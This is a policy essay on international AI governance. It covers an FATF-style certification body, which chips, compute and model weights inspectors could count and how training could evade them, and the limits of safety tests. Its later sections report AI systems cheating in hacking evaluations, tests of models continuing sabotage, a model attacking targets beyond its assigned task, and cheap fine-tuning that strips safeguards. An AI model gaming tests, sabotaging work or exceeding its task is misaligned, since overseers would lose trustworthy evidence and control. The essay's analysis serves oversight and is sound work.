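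Secrecy would still make it harder for the organisation to write its standards. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computation, so the 10^24 limit would have to fall. The people who know most about those improvements work for the companies. A government might recommend a lower limit without explaining why, much as states give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Other members would have to decide whether to trust the recommendation.

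Countries that could not afford their own technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to impose penalties themselves. The IAIO would therefore need some scientists of its own.

### A body founded by a summit declaration

In his December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager proposes a version that could start much sooner, and he thinks governments could build it within months. Leaders or ministers would found the body through a summit declaration, without a treaty, and its members would then adopt safety standards. The standards could require countries to ban models that pose severe biological risks and to make companies accept monitoring and outside evaluation. They could also bar AI from developing its successors unless the process was strictly supervised and people could stop it. The body would certify the countries that met the standards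 and name those that did not.

Suppose the members require every country to make its developers report serious incidents. The body could check whether the United States had such a rule by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending inspectors to any developer. If a country had no such rule, members could refuse to buy AI services that depended on that country, or to sell it chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its machines for printing advanced chips, and South Korea its memory systems. Even the United States and China would find some of these hard to replace.

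Reading a law does not show whether companies obey it, so the body Trager proposes would check compliance using data from the firms that supply computing power and information that leading developers agreed to share.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries

Trager takes much of this from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre. Nine regional bodies extend its reach. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, the 40 Recommendations.

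FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes how a review works. FATF's president appoints a team from a pool of trained assessors, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The team spends about four months checking whether the country has all the laws that the Recommendations require. It then assesses how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes, such as effective supervision of banks.

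FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the grey list have promised to fix the problems by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The list had 22 countries after FATF's June 2026 meeting, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026*, and 18 after four came off in October. The blacklist is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

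FATF's lists work through national law and banks' own caution, since FATF does not punish banks itself. It calls on governments to require extra checks on business with blacklisted countries. Grey-listing alone does not require American banks to make extra checks on every customer connected with the country, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* points out. But a bank that mishandles a risky client can face enormous fines. Trager writes that banks often stop dealing with blacklisted countries altogether, and that grey-listed countries face higher costs and lose investment.

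Côte d'Ivoire is a recent example of a country that changed its conduct as well as its laws. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024. Over the next two years, the country supervised its banks more strictly, made it easier to find out who owned companies, and brought more prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors visited to check that the reforms were working before FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*.

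### Finance or nuclear energy?

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired FATF's risk group, thinks AI has much more in common with finance than with nuclear weapons. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she points out that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and verifiable tests. Private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Like banks, these companies compete across borders and can spread risks that no single institution can contain.

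Unlike Trager, Wagman proposes judging companies as well as states. Panels of experts from government and industry would assess real-world results, because rules about technical procedures could be out of date within months. States and companies that passed would gain trust and access to markets, while those that failed would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

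Wagman's argument depends partly on FATF's success. She concedes the system is far from perfect but says it changed behaviour on a large scale. FATF's own figures support that claim much better for laws than for enforcement.

### Good laws, weak enforcement

FATF (2022) reports that the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later, and credits its reviews for the increase. A comparison over time cannot show how many countries would have passed such laws anyway. Still, the increase is large, and cases like Côte d'Ivoire's make FATF's explanation plausible.

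Enforcement lagged far behind. Of the 120 countries that FATF and its regional bodies had assessed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing financial crime in the private sector, and only 10% supervised businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws to stop people from hiding behind anonymous companies, but only 9% were substantially effective at applying them. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws instead of focusing on results.

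The problem persists. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. At the same meeting FATF agreed to speed up its work on gaps in how countries apply its cryptocurrency standards, which Wagman helped to shape and more than 120 countries have adopted.

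FATF found that large multinational banks generally understood and managed their risks better than small firms, estate agents and lawyers did. An AI body might have an easier job because only a few companies build frontier models, and most are large, so a national regulator could watch each of them closely. But one lapse could do more damage, especially with an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

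Reviewers would also struggle to judge whether an AI regulator was effective. FATF's assessors can look at prosecutions and at how much criminal money the police recover. A country may have avoided an AI disaster through good regulation or through luck. To tell which, reviewers would need records of which models the regulator had tested, what it had found and what it had made companies change. Some of those records would contain the secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted to keep from foreign inspectors. Reviewing only the laws would protect the secrets, but the certificate would then provide little evidence of how companies behave.

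Reviewing countries can also be slow. FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its fourth round of reviews, which began in 2013, had covered 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. FATF has since planned a shorter cycle. An AI body could review the few countries with frontier developers every year, if it could find enough people who understood the latest models.

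### Work for national AI safety bodies

Many of those people work for national AI safety bodies. A team from the Japanese and Canadian institutes, for example, could examine how another country's regulator had handled a particular model. They could ask what the regulator tested for and whether the developer fixed the problems it found, without rerunning all the tests. This would be more awkward than the International Network's current work, since grading another government's enforcement is more likely to cause offence than agreeing on test methods.

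National safety bodies would also help write the standards and test models for their own country's regulator. Internationally, they would be scientific advisers. National regulators would make decisions about companies, and the international body would decide which countries to certify.

A state would need more than a good institute to earn a certificate. Britain has one of the best institutes but no regulator that licenses frontier models, so it would fail the standard Trager and colleagues sketched. The threat of failing might push the government to create such a regulator.

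Some governments might also want their own institutes to check other countries, as the American aviation regulator does alongside ICAO. Trager and colleagues thought this could suit a government with technical insights it was unwilling to share with the IAIO. But if governments also demanded their own inspections of foreign companies, an international certificate would be worth less.

### Would trade restrictions work?

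Ho, Barnhart and colleagues examined a similar organisation in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published the month before the IAIO proposal, and warned that it might be hard to persuade states to take part. FATF's lists are powerful because its members account for about 85% of the world economy. An AI body without the United States and China would have to pressure the two countries that make the best models.

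Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do, but events in the autumn of 2026 give reason to doubt this. After the UN General Assembly, the political scientist Ian Bremmer said in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two governments had discussed setting up a channel for AI talks, but that neither was willing to slow down.

American controls on chip exports have already tested how well trade restrictions work against a large country. Within a year of the US tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei phones, which the controls were meant to prevent, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The controls may have slowed China, but they did not make it give up. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* reports that in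 July 2026 China also announced an AI cooperation organisation with 38 member countries. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries use AI, but its members could trade with one another if a rival group shut them out.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) identifies this weakness, finding that nationally enforced standards were less viable when countries were in a race to the bottom. Trade penalties can counter such a race only if they cost a country more than it expects to gain from leading in AI.

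In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose putting pressure on companies instead. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU could together admit only models that had passed pre-release tests and independent audits. They could also share testing facilities and strengthen their safety institutes. Few companies would want to lose a market of that size, and the plan could begin without American or Chinese approval. But the American government could again cut off foreign access to models if it disliked the conditions.

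### Doubts about any global regulator

Some critics oppose any global regulator. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Trump administration completely rejected global governance of AI, and that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracy and centralised control, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI firms* (Lagardien, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

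Guterres took the opposite view to Kratsios, arguing that a few countries or billionaires should not decide the future of AI, and that governments could replace crude restrictions with more precise ones once they understood what AI systems could do. Kratsios's complaint about central control applies less to certification, which would leave each government to write and enforce its own rules. The Trump administration would probably still object to foreigners assessing American law, though its own restrictions on American models show that it is less opposed to AI controls in general.

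Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has a more practical objection. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone put it all together and pretend to govern it. RIA Novosti summarised his view in its headline as opposition to global control of AI, but Grossi also called for a practical approach based on some common criteria. He wanted to work directly with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

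Grossi's common criteria are close to Trager's minimum standards. A regulator can require companies to test their most capable models without understanding everything that happens in AI, just as the IAEA can check nuclear material without running the nuclear industry. Grossi and Trager differ more about companies, since Trager would leave most contact with them to national regulators. National institutes could be useful under either approach, because they already test models for companies and advise governments.

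Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely. He said calls for a complete ban were politically understandable, but verifying one was technically almost impossible. Developers may keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has a huge number of users and spreads quickly, and both soldiers and civilians can build it into many other systems. He added that the Pentagon's attitude would be an important factor.

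Kozyulin's points about users and products are mainly arguments against a general ban on AI. A regulator of frontier models could concentrate on the few companies that train them. His point about secret development is harder to answer. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the view that verification makes a slowdown unworkable. According to the article, sceptics mainly worry that countries will reject monitoring that could expose their secrets, while the technology for protecting those secrets is not yet robust. Certification would postpone this problem by starting with public laws, but a government could still hide a project unless reviewers could detect it, perhaps by tracking computing power.

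The world could also continue with several institutions that each do part of the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single global body had faded because AI's problems were too varied, the parties too numerous and world politics too complicated. Many people expected overlapping institutions instead, and that is largely what has happened. But the Norwegian-Finnish call has since revived interest in a central body.

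National AI safety bodies would still have plenty to do without a global regulator. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to compare how they test for cyber threats and biological misuse, and how they reduce the risks they find. They would keep disputes over export controls out of these talks and require no binding commitments. The talks might grow into a wider international network, but MacCarthy and Schonander want it to deal only with managing technical risks. This arrangement would suit a White House that rejects global governance. If the experts agreed that a model was dangerous, each government would still decide for itself what to do.

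## What an AI inspector could count

The IAEA can keep accounts of plutonium because nobody can copy it. If someone takes 8 kg from a store, the store holds 8 kg less, and a careful inspector might notice. An AI inspector would need to count something that behaves similarly. The candidates are chips, data centres, the computation used in training, the finished model, and the model's capabilities.

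*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an IAEA for AI commonly object that software is intangible, that AI changes faster than institutions can, and that private companies lead the field. Many researchers have responded by focusing on hardware instead of software.

### Chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. They are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. An operator that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000 should have exactly 115,000 at the end of it. Nuclear material in a reprocessing plant is harder to account for, because measurement error can hide a real loss.

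Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each export-controlled nuclear good, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. A register of advanced chips could therefore start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have its own identity number, and its last registered holder would be responsible if it went missing.

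Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 5,000 of its 100,000 chips to another site. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips picked at random from the register has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only 1,000, the inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance. This works only if the operator cannot pass off one chip as another.

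Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments might also stockpile chips if they expect a ban on advanced AI development, and might refuse to declare chips in military data centres.

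A national AI safety body could test whether a chip's identity is easy to forge and whether someone could tamper with its security features without leaving a trace. It would be less useful for finding smuggled chips, which is a job for customs officers and intelligence agencies.

### Data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supply analysis and purchase records could help inspectors check sensitive sites without entering them.

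An inspector would also have relatively few places to look. Most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, according to Barnett. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with the kind of chips AI uses.

But the outside of a data centre reveals little about what the chips are doing. They might be training a dangerous new model or answering questions with an old one. A developer could also spread a training run across several smaller sites. This is difficult because the chips must exchange a lot of data, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for doing it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

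A national body could estimate how much training a particular site could support, and how well developers could train a model across several sites. It would have to update these estimates as training methods improved.

### Training computation

Regulators have mostly chosen to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and cloud providers can help check it without seeing the model. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large runs.

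An inspector can estimate the total number of operations in a training run in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. The second, for a standard language model, is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by roughly six. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. If the two estimates don't match, the inspector has a reason to ask questions.

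An H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training. The length of a run is therefore:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips would take 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. It would take 29 days on 100,000 chips and 19 months on the 5,000 smuggled chips. A threshold of 10^26 operations works quite well as a physical limit, because nobody could reach it quickly without a very large cluster.

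Training computation works less well as a measure of danger. Developers now use existing models to write training data for new ones, and let models spend longer on a problem after training. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have weakened the link between computation and capability. They recommend counting all the computation that directly helps set the parameters of the released model, with some defined exceptions. But even a perfect count can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

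### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose it takes 10^26 operations today to train a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that a regulator sets its threshold there. If better training methods and data reduced the amount threefold a year, about 1.1×10^25 operations would be enough two years later. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do that in 32 days, and the run would be far below the threshold.

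The true rate is probably faster than threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, 10^24 operations, 1% of the original amount, would be enough after two years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
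|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5×10^25 | 25,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1×10^25 | 11,000 |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 4×10^22 | 40 |

At the tenfold rate, the smuggled chips could finish in six days a job that would have taken them 19 months two years earlier. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the IAEA's significant quantity would shrink from 8 kg to 80 g in those two years.

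The range is so wide partly because companies rarely reveal how much computation they use, and partly because models soon get top marks on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Bengio and colleagues report an improvement of two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computation needed falls for developers matching a capability that others have already reached. Estimates also depend heavily on which models are compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation and found yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

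The bottom row of the table is probably too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over an older design grew in the experiments from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3×10^16. Someone training in secret on 40 chips would therefore benefit less from the new methods than a large company.

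Developers who follow need less computation than those who lead, because they can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with only 3% of the training computation.

A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper concludes that monitoring would have to cover a growing share of the world's computing power, or a large share from the start.

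### Who revises the threshold?

A regulator first has to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability has to fall over time, as Trager and colleagues expected. One meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise, as Belfield expected, because the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues.

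If the largest run today used 10^26 operations, the largest in two years would use 2.5×10^27. At Ho's rate, a model as capable as today's best would then need only 10^24, 2,500 times less than the largest run. A threshold low enough to catch that model would also catch many harmless ones. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because counting operations becomes a harder way to track a fixed level of capability over time. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but a regulator would need other ways to deal with older capabilities as models needed fewer operations to reach them.

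In the European Union, both science and politics influence this decision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

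The Commission had advice from outside experts, whom its own science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had brought together to work on such questions with its AI Office. The experts produced six reports, including the one in which Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold and said they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

An international regulator would need this kind of advice permanently. National AI safety bodies are well placed to give it because they can compare test results with confidential figures on computation that outside experts rarely have. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only developer of reasoning models to have published details of how it used its computing power.

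The need for constant revision strengthens the case for a scientific adviser but weakens the comparison with the IAEA. An IAEA inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing can point to a quantity the agency fixed long before the dispute. An AI inspector who finds an undeclared training run of 2×10^24 operations might also have to defend that year's threshold. A state that disliked the finding could attack the threshold or the country whose scientists proposed it.

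### The finished model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The files for the top open-weight models come to about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inspector could find every declared copy and still not know how many others exist.

A state cannot easily prove that it has destroyed a dangerous model, because developers store many copies during training, on different chips and at different stages. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it, so a model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

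Open-weight models often follow the best closed ones within months. Ho mentions DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 in that time while using less training computation. Gomes thinks open weights are much more like encryption software than centrifuges. The United States failed to stop the spread of encryption software with export controls in the 1990s.

Users can also change a model after its release. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. This worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could adjust. No training threshold would catch such a small change.

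Gomes opposes relying on restrictions because many countries cannot train their own models and depend on open ones, and because bans may push users towards unsupervised suppliers. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run the models. Barnett would instead prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing such a model once it has been trained would require monitoring even small clusters.

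Barnett's argument is stronger for the most dangerous models. Chip controls would do little about a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and new chips would take many years to replace all the old ones. For less dangerous models, Gomes is right that a ban could harm poor countries a great deal and still fail.

Before a developer releases a model's weights, a national body can check how well the developer protects them from theft. Once people have downloaded the model, the body can quickly test it and tell governments what anyone can now do with it.

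### Capabilities

A regulator most wants to know what a model can do, but a model's abilities leave no physical trace. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI has no equivalent. A test can show that a model has a particular ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Rost adds that physical inspection does not require inspectors to be as capable as what they inspect. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. But people who test a model that is better than they are at hacking may not recognise everything it can do. Rost thinks an IAEA for AI would have to solve this problem, or it would copy the IAEA's form without having the knowledge the IAEA relies on.

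The contrast is slightly overstated, because the IAEA cannot prove that no secret plant exists either. Counting chips also has the advantage Rost describes, since an inspector can check identity numbers without understanding any AI model. But the regulator would depend heavily on national bodies and their tests to work out what a given amount of computation could produce, and the reliability of those tests is a separate problem.

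### What monitoring can do today

Some checks need no new technology. Companies can report their chips, auditors can visit warehouses, and analysts can study satellite images. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off. This would be easy to verify but very expensive, because people could no longer use existing models on those chips either.

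Researchers have demonstrated some of the more ambitious methods on a small scale. One uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove which program it is running. Gomes describes a test of small DeepSeek models in such an enclave. Most enclaves are on general-purpose processors, and AI chips ran the models about 12 times faster on average. Other researchers have built prototypes that stop people from secretly duplicating a program inside an enclave. None of this yet amounts to a system that could monitor the training of a frontier model.

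Checking a chip's location may be easier. The monitor sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. A signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, so a chip that is much further away than its owner claims cannot answer in time. Belfield considers this the best developed idea for locating chips remotely. It would not show what a chip was doing.

The most powerful methods are still proposals. One, called FlexHEG, would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. The processor could certify that a training run had stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing anything else about the model. Most chips already in use would lack this hardware and would keep working for years. Barnett writes that monitoring methods still have to progress beyond prototypes and demonstrations and become strong enough to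 withstand attacks by states.

Some designs would also let an authority slow or disable a chip remotely. Few countries would want to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off, so Gomes suggests requiring several parties to approve any such order and letting independent auditors see a record of it.

National bodies could help by trying to break these systems before anyone relies on them, much as the IAEA has experts look for security flaws in its instruments. Laboratories in several countries should do this, because the country that designs a chip may know of weaknesses in it that others do not.

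### Physical and digital objects

Belfield replies to the critics that making a model is a tangible process, even if the model itself is intangible. By 2030, the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An inspector could concentrate on the five or ten biggest AI companies. Belfield compares training to uranium enrichment, a difficult and visible step that comes before the dangerous product exists.

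This is convincing for frontier models, and it partly answers the objection about private companies. Private ownership of the data centres matters less if there are only a few of them, and counting their chips would reveal fewer secrets than examining the companies' models.

Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train across many small sites. Ho's estimate suggests that efficiency is already improving very quickly. The largest training runs may well stay visible while the capabilities of older models come to require so little computing power that developers can reproduce them without inspectors noticing.

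Monitoring computation would therefore mainly give governments time. At Ho's rate, about two years would pass between the first model that needed 100,000 chips and an equally capable one that needed only 1,000. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on the materials for making pathogens. The delay would be much shorter if the first developer released the model's weights or a thief stole them.

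Hatz's review includes a more hopeful view from Baker, who argued in 2023 that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. A chip register would be a practical first step because a few companies already know where most new chips go. The longer governments wait to create one, the more unregistered chips inspectors would later have to find.

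## Whether AI tests can support binding decisions

A regulator that orders a company to hold back a model has to defend the order against people who know the model much better than the regulator does. National AI safety bodies would supply most of the regulator's evidence, and its strength depends on what they are trying to show. Testers can prove that a model can break into a network by watching it do so once, but to prove that it cannot, or that it never would, they would have to rule out a break-in under every condition they had not tried.

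### What the British institute has found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its results, so it is a good source of findings that a regulator could use. In 2025 and 2026, AISI reported on hacking, biology, fraud, political persuasion, the strength of safeguards and whether models act against their users' intentions. It tested American models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

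The hacking results are the clearest. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps without help. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the Anthropic model as a step up from earlier ones. A newer version soon became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On 1 December, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy.

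| Cyber range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models started without login details and had to take control of a fictional company's research network. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. If its 12 runs were independent, its true success rate on this test is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

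That result is firm, but it covers only one simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the network differed from a real one. No human defenders were watching it, and it used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

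Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. A regulator might well act on that judgement, and a company challenging the regulator would probably object to the router first.

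A test score can overstate or understate a model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate scores. It also found that models did better when they could use more computation during a test, so a low score may partly reflect how much computation the testers provided.

Findings about safeguards are easier to act on. Testers who get round a model's safeguards can show the company how they did it, and the company can repeat the attack, fix the weakness and invite them to try again. AISI's work on GPT-5 led to such fixes before release. A regulator could order such a repair with some confidence, but it could not conclude that the repaired model was secure. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that found universal jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards that work for many different requests) even in the best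 defended systems.

In November 2025 AISI said that testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do, and called such tests "still nascent". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they examined, though some often refused to do the work at all.

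In late April 2026, AISI reported that it had run two tests on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In the first, testers gave the models ordinary safety research tasks and checked whether they sabotaged the work unprompted. In the second, the models took over work that an earlier agent had apparently begun to sabotage, and testers checked whether they continued. The second test can reveal a willingness to sabotage that the first would miss, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would start sabotaging research by itself.

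A worrying test result does not by itself delay a model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before its release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI could warn OpenAI and the public, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

### Testing by permission

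The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that AISI gets its access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. These agreements can give it more access than an ordinary customer gets. For hacking tests, for example, AISI can have a developer's filters switched off so that it measures what the model can do, not just what the filters let through.

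CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, so neither body can make a company hand over a model. If a company declines, the testers can examine the public version after its release, with its filters on. By then a warning may be too late to prevent harm.

If a regulator could restrict only the models that companies volunteered for testing, a company with a dangerous model would have an incentive to refuse testing. The regulator would therefore need to treat refusal as a reason to withhold permission. It would also have to specify which version the testers receive, for how long, and whether they can see the model's reasoning and switch off its filters, because a company could otherwise comply by offering a weaker version for two days.

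AISI has not asked for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

### When institutes test together

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The International Network has also run joint exercises. According to AISI, one in July 2025 aimed to improve how AI agents are tested and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats.

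Joint testing by two institutes is the closest that AI testing comes to the IAEA's practice of sending one sample to two laboratories. But the IAEA's laboratories work separately, while two institutes that plan a test together and publish one result may share a mistake. If a second institute had built its own version of Zero Energy, for example, it probably would not have made the same error with the router.

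Two institutes that tested the same model separately would often disagree, even if both were careful. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on Cooling Tower is 30%, in line with its 3 successes in 10 attempts. An institute that tried once would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail. One that tried three times would still have a 34% chance of seeing only failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An institute would need nine attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

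Laboratories would be even more likely to disagree if they had different limits on computation. A regulator would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, or a company would cite the results of whichever laboratory had tested less thoroughly.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a perfect test result also cannot show that a model never fails. Suppose an institute asks a model for help with a weapon 300 times, and the model refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The institute can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about 1% of the time.

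When there are no failures, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

The institute would need about 3,000 trials with no successful requests to support a limit of 0.1% on the success rate, and 3 million to support a limit of one in a million. Even a 1% success rate could be far too high for a popular model, because if people made 10,000 such requests a day, about 100 could succeed.

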